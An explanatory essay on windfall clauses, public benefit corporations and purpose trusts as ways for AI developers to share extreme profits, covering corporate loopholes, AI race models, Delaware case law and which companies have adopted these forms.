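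Even with section 122(18), shareholders can still argue that directors breached their fiduciary duty by signing or performing an agreement. The lawyer Nicholas O'Keefe (not Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote about the windfall clause) expected companies to respond with "fiduciary out" terms, which let directors abandon an agreement when their duties require it, according to Foley & Lardner's *Nicholas O'Keefe Offers Insight on Amendments to Delaware Corporation Law* (2024). Harbour should refuse any such term. A windfall clause costs shareholders most in the year it is meant to pay out, so directors could use the term to avoid paying as soon as the money fell due. According to the 2020 report, directors have no implied right to abandon the agreement either, because if they acted properly when they signed, their duties do not later require them to break the contract.

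All this depends on Delaware law, which companies can influence. Kahan and Rock (2025), in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, attribute the recent upheaval in the state's lawmaking partly to companies whose controlling shareholders can credibly threaten to incorporate elsewhere. Tarn's founder could make the same threat, or carry it out. The contract should therefore specify its governing law and which courts will hear disputes, and it should apply wherever Tarn is incorporated.

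### How Tarn could escape

Suppose Tarn and Harbour put the 10% promise into a short contract. A few years later, the $25 billion year is approaching, and the founder would like to keep the $2.4 billion Tarn will owe.

**Moving profits to an affiliate.** The founder sets up Tarn Overseas, which has the same shareholders as Tarn, and Tarn licenses its software to the new company for a small fee. Tarn reports a profit of $900 million and Tarn Overseas reports $24.1 billion. Harbour gets nothing because Tarn's own profit is below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that the clause should cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and should be triggered by their combined profit. Otherwise Tarn could split the $25 billion evenly among 25 subsidiaries, and none would exceed the threshold. To catch a sister company such as Tarn Overseas, the definition also has to include any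 business under common control, and those businesses have to sign. Harbour could also argue that Tarn had acted in bad faith or had moved assets to cheat a creditor, but it would have to prove its claim.

Tarn could also move the profits by selling the software to an unrelated company. The 2020 report argued that this would not benefit Tarn's owners, because the sale price counts as profit and they would lose by accepting less than the software's full value. That holds when the software's value is known, but not when it is uncertain. Suppose an early project has a 1% chance of being worth $90 billion and is otherwise worthless. Its fair price is $900 million, which is below the threshold, so if Tarn has no other profit that year it can sell the project and owe nothing. If it kept the project and sold it after a success, it would owe $8.9 billion. Since success has a 1% chance, selling early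 to a company outside the clause saves the owners $89 million on average. Drafters can address this by making the buyer of any important AI asset take on the clause too.

**Merging with another company.** Granite, a larger company that never signed, offers to buy Tarn. If the two merge, the combined company inherits Tarn's contracts. But Granite already makes $40 billion a year, and 10% of the combined profit above $1 billion would be $6.4 billion, so Granite will not pay much for Tarn. If the clause covers only Tarn's old business, Granite's accountants will decide how much of the joint profit that business earned. More likely, Granite will keep Tarn as a separate subsidiary and have its own engineers build the next product, which the clause would not cover.

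The usual protection is a term that forbids any merger unless the buyer and its ultimate parent sign the clause, and that sets in advance a formula for measuring profit afterwards. Harbour has to enforce this term before the deal closes. In *Arnold v. Society for Savings Bancorp*, directors had given shareholders misleading information about a merger, but the Court of Chancery still refused to unwind it because the buyer had relied on the merger in good faith. After closing, Granite could defend itself against Harbour with the same fairness argument that protects Harbour from Tarn's shareholders. So the contract should also require payment of a fixed sum at closing if the buyer has not signed. If the sum is too large, though, a court may treat it as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

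**Adding a new parent company.** Tarn's shareholders swap their shares for shares in Tarn Holdings, which then develops every new product in separate subsidiaries. Tarn keeps its old translation software and its windfall clause. The contract cannot bind Tarn Holdings, which did not exist when Tarn signed. Tarn can promise not to cooperate in the swap, but its shareholders are the ones who exchange their shares. The founder should therefore sign the contract too, and the charter should limit shareholders' ability to transfer control to a company that has not signed. In the simplest version of this escape, the founder and the fifty best engineers resign and start a new company. Drafting offers no good way to prevent this, because California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor.

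**Renegotiating with a friendly charity.** The parties to a contract can change or cancel it whenever they both agree. If the founder's friends run Harbour, they might agree to cancel the clause in return for $50 million now. The contract can require an independent body to approve any change, or divide the claim among several distributors so that no single distributor can release Tarn from all of it. O'Keefe and colleagues also borrowed the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's suggestion that a charity give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose.

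None of this helps much if the friends act early, while a windfall still looks unlikely. $50 million may then be a fair price for the clause. Tarn's directors can justify signing it because its expected cost is low, and Harbour's trustees can use the same reasoning to justify selling it for little. Forbidding all changes would stop them, but it would also stop anyone from repairing a bad formula or making room for a global tax.

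**Going bankrupt.** Tarn borrows $60 billion for data centres and runs out of money a year before its software becomes highly profitable. Unlike the other creditors, who can prove what they are owed, Harbour has a claim that depends on profits Tarn has not made. The bankruptcy court has to estimate the claim's value and may settle on about $20 million. If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, Harbour gets $6 million. The court can then approve a sale of the software free of the clause, and the buyer earns the $25 billion.

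Harbour could ask at the start for a legal charge over the software, which would put its claim ahead of ordinary lenders' claims in a bankruptcy. But few lenders would finance a company whose main asset was already pledged to a charity for an unlimited amount. Shares would not help, because shareholders are paid last. This lack of protection in bankruptcy matters more for AI developers than for ordinary companies because they now spend so much ahead of their profits, and careful drafting does little to fix it.

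Even a tightly drafted contract is of little use if the charity can't afford to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that a company that owes a windfall payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, with every reason to fight the claim or put pressure on lawmakers and judges. They suggested that the signatory should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI system that would provide an advantage in court. Both terms are sensible, but Harbour should collect the legal fees in advance and hold them in an account outside Tarn's control. Otherwise, it may have to sue Tarn for the fees before it can sue for the windfall payment.

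## Getting competing companies to sign

Even a windfall clause without loopholes raises no money if the company that earns the windfall never signed it. Signing is voluntary, so the clause has to appeal to several competing companies, all of which answer to investors.

### Reasons to sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expected a company to benefit as soon as it signed, possibly decades before it made any large payment. Signing might improve its reputation with customers and with AI researchers, some of whom had protested against projects at Google and Microsoft. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A gap that large probably also reflects other differences between the firms, and a promise about remote profits is a weak reason to accept lower pay.

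Political risk is a stronger motive. If one company earned trillions while unemployment soared, governments might tax it heavily or seize it, so a company that refuses to sign may not keep all its profits. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the atomic bomb, made so much money that it worried about nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

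AI companies now face some of this pressure. In July, the American president raised the idea of a public "contribution" from US AI companies but gave few details (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). A windfall clause would protect a company from a levy only if governments accepted the clause instead, and no signatory can count on that.

A clause also provides the mutual insurance that Bostrom and colleagues had in mind, because some of the winner's money may go to causes the losers care about.

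### Reasons to refuse

Investors may prefer a rival that has not signed. Suppose they think Tarn is worth $10 billion, and half of that value comes from a small chance of a windfall. A clause that takes 16% of the windfall lowers Tarn's value to $9.2 billion. To raise $1 billion, Tarn then has to sell 10.9% of the company instead of 10%.

Giving new investors preferred stock would do little to protect them from the cost of a windfall clause. Being paid before the charity matters most when a company has too little money to pay everyone, and a company with a windfall has plenty. To protect new investors fully, the clause would have to exempt their shares, and a start-up that kept selling new shares would soon have exempted most of its shares.

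AI developers depend heavily on investors. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, cites Anthropic's listing papers, which show an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue is about a quarter of the yearly profit at which payments begin under the 2020 schedule, so signing would cost Anthropic nothing in the near term. Its investors, however, are paying for profits they expect much later. Lévesque argues that leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up putting their finances ahead of their mission when the two conflict.

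Signing could also attract hostile politicians by suggesting that the company expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that directors who thought a windfall likely would struggle to justify signing, so a signature suggests that they think it unlikely. This is a fair reply, but it also implies that the companies with the best chance of a windfall would be the hardest to sign up.

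Competition law also complicates joint action by rivals. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that American regulators accept that joint charitable efforts can be harmless. They also noted that leading American firms in the 1960s and 1970s formed an informal "5 percent club" to donate 5% of their pre-tax earnings. The legal comparison *England & Wales & Windfalls* answers "Maybe" to the question of whether a clause would breach competition law in England and Wales.

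### How sharing the prize changes a race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack examined whether the insurance motive could lead companies to sign. They added a windfall clause to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would irreversibly change most of life and society.

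Each company has a capability, which is how fast it could develop the system without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff is 1 and a loser's is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At e = 0.5, a company values a rival's victory half as much as its own.

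Suppose Tarn has a capability of 1.2, an invented rival called Kestrel has 1.0, and both know this. If both chose complete safety, Tarn would win and Kestrel would get 0.5. But Kestrel could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. Tarn would have to cut its own safety in response, and the undercutting would continue until Tarn's safety reached 0.4. Kestrel could then win only by going below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2, while losing would give it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So Tarn wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

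Now suppose both companies sign a clause that makes the winner donate a share t of the prize. Each values a donated dollar at 70 cents, whichever company donates it. In the model's terms, their "donation enmity" d is 0.3. Without a disaster, the payoffs become:

winner: 1 − td

loser: (1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − d)

With a 50% pledge, winning is worth 0.85 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.60 instead of 0.50. Kestrel has less to gain by undercutting, so Tarn can be more careful and still win. If g is the gap between their capabilities, Tarn's safety is:

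s = g × (1 − td) ÷ (e × (1 − t)), up to a maximum of 1

The payoffs in the table below take the chance of disaster into account.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Tarn's expected payoff | Kestrel's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 47% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 68% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

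Tarn gains from giving away half the prize because the pledge makes it much more likely that there will be a prize. Its best pledge is 68%, the lowest that brings complete safety. Under the 2020 schedule, the company with $6 trillion in profits would owe only 16%, and even a 20% pledge barely changes the race in this example.

Bova and colleagues made the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A company then only has to prefer a race where everyone has signed to one where nobody has. Signing alone is riskier. If only Tarn made the 50% pledge, its safety would still rise to 50%. But if wary investors slowed Tarn down and shrank its lead from 0.2 to 0.15, its safety would be 37.5% and its payoff 0.32, which is worse than having no clause. Requiring everyone to sign, however, lets any one company block the agreement, and a new competitor could appear after the others have signed.

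### Before and after the companies know who is ahead

In the paper's standard case, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2. They sign an "early" clause before they know either capability, so each compares signing with its average result in a race without a clause. By the paper's formulas, that race has a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company. Pledging the whole prize removes the reason to cut safety, so both companies gain from the pledge if they value a donated dollar at more than 58 cents. Companies should be more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, for example, the chance of disaster rises to 45% and the break-even value falls to 33 cents.

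With a "late" clause, the companies already know who is ahead. Only the leader needs persuading, because the others gain from any clause that suits the leader. In the example with Tarn and Kestrel, such a clause exists if they value a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. Bova and colleagues found that a late clause is often easier to agree on than an early one, partly because companies can set the pledge just high enough to make the leader completely safe. They also concluded that companies that signed an early clause would have no incentive to leave it after learning their positions.

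The paper's own formulas contradict this when the leader is well ahead. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e can choose complete safety without a clause, so a clause only costs it money. This happens 56% of the time in the standard two-company case. If the companies had pledged the whole prize early and valued donations at 70 cents on the dollar, the leader would prefer no clause in 68% of cases. The contract therefore has to keep the leader from withdrawing, since it would often be better off doing so.

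The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that any contract could hold a company to a windfall clause, in a 2020 critique that Cullen O'Keefe posted in 2022 as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. Leike reasoned that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape. That figure fits Bostrom's original clause, which would distribute all profits above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, the company would owe about $2 trillion and would have no reason to spend more than that on escaping. Both sums far exceed the $10 million that Leike imagined as a very generous budget for drafting the clause.

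Bova replied that wealthy states might pay to defend the clause. O'Keefe was not very persuaded by the critique either, and recommended only a few identifiable recipients, who would have good reason to sue. Still, doubt about payment weakens the clause before anyone goes to court. If Tarn and Kestrel both thought the winner had only an even chance of honouring the 68% pledge, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 100% to 54%.

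### Whether a clause could speed up the race

Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that a clause could make the race more dangerous by putting the donations under the chief executive's control. Suppose the chief executive of the company with $6 trillion in profits owns 10% of the shares. The clause would cost the chief executive about $96 billion before tax, a tenth of the $956 billion the company owes. In return, the chief executive would direct the whole $956 billion. They could not spend it on yachts, but they could give it to political causes, which many very rich people care about more.

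The clause would also make losing to a competitor worse. Executives often own shares in many companies through investment funds, so they gain a little when a competitor wins. Larks pointed out that the clause reduces that gain and gives the winner, whose politics they may detest, trillions to spend.

Bova and colleagues assumed that the winner and the losers value a donated dollar equally. They did not model Larks's case, but their equations extend to it. If the winner directs the donations and values each dollar at 90 cents, while the loser values it at 20 cents, a 50% pledge makes winning worth 0.95 and losing worth 0.35. Tarn's safety then falls from 40% without a clause to 32% with one. Donations that both companies valued at 70 cents raised it to 68%. With an enmity of 0.5, the clause makes the race more dangerous whenever the loser values a donated dollar less than half as much as the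 winner does.

The two results differ mainly because of who chooses the recipients. One commenter on Larks's post noted that the 2020 report's sketches send the money to a trust outside the company's control. Larks answered that no signatory seemed to have created a binding trust, and that managers would greatly influence the design of any that was created. Another commenter asked about board oversight, but Larks expected start-up boards, often full of the founder's friends, to stop only gross abuses. Letting shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings would weaken the chief executive's incentive, but for shareholders who already give to charity this might differ little from a dividend.

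Larks's remedy was for all the companies to name the same recipients in advance. One option was to give everyone in the world an equal cash payment, though this would be hard to carry out. This should work in the race model, provided rival executives value those payments about equally. But it conflicts with another suggestion in the 2020 report, that companies might be more willing to sign if they had some influence over the spending. Giving them more influence would strengthen Larks's objection.

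### Who has signed

By December 2026, no AI company had publicly signed a windfall clause of the kind proposed in 2020. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AABoyles (2020) asked in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* whether one would do so by 2025. The final estimate from 121 forecasters was 1%, and the question resolved as "No" in February 2025. A company could have signed secretly, but it would have given up the goodwill that is one of the main reasons to sign.

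Companies have since offered other ways to share their gains. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that in October Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. In April, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, and Elon Musk pledged to donate some SpaceX shares. None of these plans commits a company to pay out a rising share of extreme profits. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns came closer, but it predates the 2020 report. Gifts of shares do have a practical advantage, because a company can make them without waiting for its rivals.

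Nonprofits have done much of the promotion of the windfall clause since 2020. The Future of Life Institute presented it as a way to fund the Windfall Trust, in which everyone on earth would own a share. In a recorded talk, Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova described a basic income that would start with the poorest people. The trust's more recent work is aimed at governments, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers policymakers a starting point for planning their response to economic disruption from AI. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* criticises the clause for taking effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

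## Incorporating as a public benefit corporation

No AI developer has publicly signed a windfall clause, but two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Maryland introduced this kind of company in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. Delaware's version matters most because every PBC on an American stock exchange at the end of 2023 had a Delaware charter.

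### What Delaware law requires

Suppose Tarn, the invented software company, becomes a PBC. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative effect, on somebody other than its shareholders. The effect can be charitable, economic, medical, scientific or technological, among other things, so almost any useful product qualifies. Tarn could choose "making accurate translation available in every language". It could also choose something measurable, such as giving a tenth of its profits to schools, but the law does not require a figure. Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). A court could not use that wording to calculate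 how much money Anthropic owes anyone.

Tarn's directors must balance the interests of the shareholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and the benefit named in the charter, but the statute doesn't assign weights to the three. Two boards could therefore face the same facts and make opposite decisions without either one breaking the law. The statute also protects directors much as the business judgment rule does. If they are informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares in Tarn doesn't by itself create a conflict, even though it gives a director a reason to prefer dividends. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the interests at all, the failure doesn't count as bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Because company charters customarily excuse directors from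 paying damages for mistakes made in good faith, a director who neglects the public benefit will rarely owe any.

At least every two years, Tarn must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The board sets the objectives and standards, reports the facts and assesses its own success. Tarn doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both. Other states have reporting rules, but the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes Minnesota as the only state that effectively enforces them.

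Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. For Tarn, which is worth $400 million, going public would cut the minimum holding from $8 million to $2 million. For a company worth $1 trillion, it would cut it from $20 billion to $2 million. So an AI developer that joins the stock market exposes itself to far more possible lawsuits, and a charity could buy enough shares to bring one. (In most such suits, it would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision.)

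The public has no right to sue over a company's public benefit, because directors owe no duty to people just because they would gain from it. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) gives the example of a charter that promises to support a particular city's economy. The city could not sue if the company ignored that promise.

Shareholders can also end the arrangement, with the approval of a simple majority of shares. This took two-thirds until the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the threshold. The bill also let ordinary Delaware companies become PBCs by a simple majority, which had at first taken 90% and, from 2015, two-thirds. It abolished appraisal rights for shareholders who object when their company becomes a PBC. Those rights had let them demand that the company buy their shares at a price set by a court.

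The 2020 changes made the form easier to adopt and to abandon. Tarn's founder, with 60% of the votes, could now make the company a PBC one year and an ordinary company the next. Under the old rule, the founder would have needed support from the staff or the pension fund for each change.

### A takeover bid the directors dislike

Suppose Granite, the larger company from the earlier merger example, offers $60 a share for Tarn, whose advisers think the shares are worth $45. Granite plans to drop every language that loses money, which would cut off millions of users.

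The directors of an ordinary company can refuse a takeover bid if they believe shareholders would do better by waiting, but they can't sacrifice the shareholders' gain for the sake of the company's users. If they decide to sell control, the *Revlon* doctrine requires them to seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), thinks Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing Elon Musk's offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

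As directors of a PBC, Tarn's board members could weigh the users' losses against the extra $15 a share and turn Granite down. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that Delaware had no ruling on how this would work until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided its first case on the duties of PBC directors.

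The case was about MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to fall below the $17 million in cash that its lenders required. Two investment funds, which already held 25.5% of its common stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered $20 million in new financing. In return, they wanted to convert the debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. The conversion would give the funds almost 85% of the company. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

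Several shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer. The judge, Nathan Cook (2026), dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* He held that directors of a PBC have no duty to get the best price when they sell control, because such a duty would conflict with their duty to balance other interests. A court might still ask whether their balancing was reasonable, but Cook did not have to decide this because the shareholders' complaint was only about the price, which concerns one of the three interests. They had not alleged that the committee ignored the students or the company's mission. They later argued that no balancing had taken place, but Cook held that they had raised this too late and without supporting facts.

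The ruling supports Tarn's board if it refuses Granite's bid, but it also makes a PBC's directors harder to challenge for accepting a bad one. MPower's committee gave up control at a price about 85% below the last round, against the wishes of most shareholders, and nobody had to establish whether the deal was good for students. The funds were protected too, because the statute treated the committee as having satisfied its duties, so there was no breach they could have aided.

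The directors also lose the freedom to refuse if they lose their seats. If Tarn's founder wanted Granite's $60, the founder could elect a new board or sell the 6 million shares.

### A board that gives nothing to the public

The Delaware statute doesn't require a PBC to give money away. Suppose Tarn's directors, in the $25 billion year, propose to pay the entire $20 billion left after tax to shareholders. They commission a report on the company's effect on the public, discuss it for an afternoon, and conclude that selling good translation software is itself the public benefit. The decision would almost certainly stand, because the directors are informed, their own shares don't count as a conflict of interest, and sensible businesspeople often approve large dividends.

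A person who lost a translation job to Tarn's software has no claim. The staff own 10% of Tarn and could sue, but if the lawsuit somehow led Tarn to donate $2.4 billion, their share of the cost would be $240 million before any tax savings. They would also struggle to win damages, because the board's failure to donate has not cost them anything.

A founder who wanted a stronger commitment could write one into the charter. The charter could name the payment itself as the public benefit, with a formula like those in windfall clauses. It could also define a failure to balance interests as bad faith, require an annual public report with an outside audit, and require a large majority of votes to change any of these terms. The duty would then be much clearer, but a contract with a charity would still be useful because it gives someone other than the shareholders a right to sue.

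The PBC form is more useful to directors who *want* to share profits. If an AI developer were a PBC whose charter named sharing AI's gains as a public benefit, its directors could argue that signing a windfall clause with an expected cost of $17 billion was balancing that the statute protects. They would still have to inform themselves and stay independent of the charity. But no Delaware court has tested the protection on a large gift, and a shareholder would surely argue that $17 billion was too much for any sensible person to approve.

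### How listed PBCs have behaved

The education company Laureate became the first PBC on the stock market in February 2017. Others include the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker. The software company Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021. As Ortutay notes, all the listed PBCs are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Dammann collected the charters of all nineteen companies that had been listed PBCs by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company that existed only to buy another business. Dammann then matched each of the seventeen with financial data to twenty ordinary Delaware companies of similar size that had been public for the same number of years. The PBCs paid almost no dividends, while the ordinary companies paid dividends of about 1% of their assets. The PBCs' book leverage, a measure of debt relative to assets, was 12%, compared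 with 24% for the ordinary companies.

Dammann suggested that PBCs might pay smaller dividends because they expect to spend money on their social goals, but called any explanation conjecture. The figures come from each company's first year on the market as a PBC, when the PBCs' return on assets averaged −17%, compared with −12% for the ordinary companies. Companies losing money at that rate have little to give to anyone, so the study provides very little evidence about what a PBC would do with a windfall.

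Dammann found that only four of the nineteen charters required more than a simple majority to drop PBC status or change the public benefit. Thirteen of the other fifteen had such a requirement for changing other parts of the charter, so their lawyers clearly knew how to make a term hard to repeal. Dammann thinks inexperience is part of the reason they didn't protect the public benefit this way, since law firms that had worked on more of these companies tended to write stronger commitments. Some founders may also have wanted the commitment to be easy to drop.

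Nine of the nineteen had dual-class shares, which give some holders, usually the founders, extra votes. That can protect a public purpose from outside investors, but not from the founders. Sixteen were certified, or had a subsidiary certified, by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social performance. Yet their environmental, social and governance ratings did not differ significantly from those of ordinary companies. With so few PBCs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

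Investors have been willing to fund PBCs, at least when they are start-ups. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, examined 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds, including leading mainstream ones, had invested more than $2.5 billion in them. Investors may value a public purpose, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

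### Which AI developers are PBCs

As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI are the two PBCs among the leading American developers. Anthropic became a PBC before it added its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI converted its business to a PBC in October 2025, after what Delaware's attorney general called "a long and intensive negotiation" (Delaware News (2025)).

Elon Musk's xAI was a third. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and publish a report, a stricter requirement than Delaware's.

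By May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, xAI had dropped the status. It did not announce the change, which came to light through records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A year later, Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. The company merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). Customers or employees who had chosen xAI because of its legal status had no say in the decision to drop it, and may not have known about it.

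After Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned the shares, so the managers could not vote for a new structure themselves. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

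### Is discretion enough?

Critics of the PBC form argue that it lets directors serve the public but gives them little reason to. Lévesque compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three promise to benefit humanity in similar words, although DeepMind has no special legal form. Lévesque adds in *Coming Soon* (2026) that approaching stock-market listings increase the financial pressure on such commitments. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher quoted by Ortutay, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive. Kreps also worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced their work is good for humanity that they may not ask how to measure the benefit.

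Defenders answer that the PBC is meant to give directors discretion. The interests of workers and the wider public count for their own sake in a PBC, while directors of an ordinary company may consider them only as a means of increasing shareholders' long-term returns. Simmerman and colleagues read the MPower ruling as confirming that informed and independent directors have "significant protection and flexibility". (Simmerman was one of the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust.) If any member of the public could sue, directors would lose much of that flexibility, since almost any decision by an AI developer harms somebody. Dammann also thinks it is too early for tighter rules, because companies are still trying out different charter terms and their lawyers are getting better at writing them.

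The defenders are right that the form removes a legal obstacle for directors who want to share a company's gains, but it does little to make other directors share them. Shareholders normally choose the directors, and they have a financial interest in dividends. A PBC's value to the public therefore depends heavily on who elects its directors. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have agreed. Morley and colleagues describe becoming a PBC as only the company's first step, and they describe a trust with the power to elect directors as its main innovation.

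## Putting a company's shares in a purpose trust

A purpose trust can take the power to elect a company's directors away from people who profit from dividends. Its trustees must use the shares for the purpose stated in the trust deed, which sets the trust's terms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors in this way, and Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* proposes purpose trusts for AI companies generally. For centuries, however, courts would not have enforced such a trust.

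### Why courts refused trusts without beneficiaries

Common law judges usually refused to enforce a trust that had no beneficiary, because nobody could sue if the trustees misused the property. A grandchild can sue over money left in trust for them, but nobody can do so when shares are left to trustees "to keep my company independent".

Charitable trusts were the exception. English law has recognised them since 1601, and a public official, in most American states the attorney general, can enforce them for the public. But a purpose could be well-meant without being charitable. *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* (Gary, 2025) gives the example of a trust that makes a small gift to every child in a school for candy on the last day of term. The gift neither relieves poverty nor educates anyone, so the trust would fail and the money would go back to the giver's estate. In 1957 an English judge refused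 to uphold the playwright George Bernard Shaw's bequest for developing a new alphabet.

Judges made exceptions for graves, religious masses and pets. They let a willing trustee carry out the dead person's wish as an "honorary trust", but nobody could force the trustee to do it, and the heirs could claim the money if the trustee did nothing.

They also limited how long such a trust could last. The rule against perpetuities stops people from controlling property long after their deaths. The limit is traditionally the lifetime of someone already alive plus 21 years. A purpose has no lifetime, so a purpose trust could normally last only 21 years.

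### What the statutes changed

Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, made purpose trusts enforceable. Its drafters were thinking mainly of graves and small acts of generosity, according to Gary, a law professor who helped write Oregon's 2019 statute. Delaware removed the restrictions that make section 409 awkward for a company, and Oregon's statute created a separate kind of trust for businesses.

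| | Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Delaware, title 12, section 3556 | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 21 years suggested; some states allow 90 or more | No limit | No limit if the deed says so |
| Enforcement | A person named in the deed or by a court | An enforcer named in the deed or by a court; the deed can give one person the sole right to sue | An enforcer named in the deed or by a court, with a beneficiary's legal rights |
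| Court's power | Can remove property the purpose does not need | Can redirect the property if the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust no longer serves any purpose, unless the deed provides otherwise | Has no special power to remove surplus; decides who gets the property if the trust ends and the deed is silent |

A court's power to remove surplus property from a purpose trust could divert much of a windfall. A court used a similar rule to cut the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's trust for her dog to $2 million. Suppose the founder of Tarn, the invented software company, puts a 60% stake into a section 409 trust "to keep translation available in every language". After the $25 billion year, the stake might be worth $180 billion, and a judge could find that the purpose requires only a fraction of this. Under Vermont's version of the section, reproduced in FindLaw's *Noncharitable trust without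 ascertainable beneficiary*, the surplus then goes to the founder or the founder's heirs unless the deed provides otherwise. A deed in a state with this rule should therefore name a charity to receive any surplus.

### Writing the purpose and choosing a state

The purpose comes first, because it determines what the trustees must do and what an enforcer can sue over. Delaware accepts any purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", so "to use Tarn for the good of humanity" would probably be valid. But it would be nearly useless in court, because the trustees, like a PBC's directors, could argue that cheap translation is benefit enough. Commons OS's *Perpetual Purpose Trust*, an unsigned online guide, also lists a vague purpose as a common failure.

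A purpose can be too narrow as well. A trust to support translation software may have nothing sensible to do if general-purpose AI replaces it. The founder could combine a broad aim with a few duties an accountant can check, such as keeping a majority of the votes and passing on a stated share of any dividends. If outsiders are meant to receive money, the purpose has to mention them, because trustees can use the trust's property only for its purpose.

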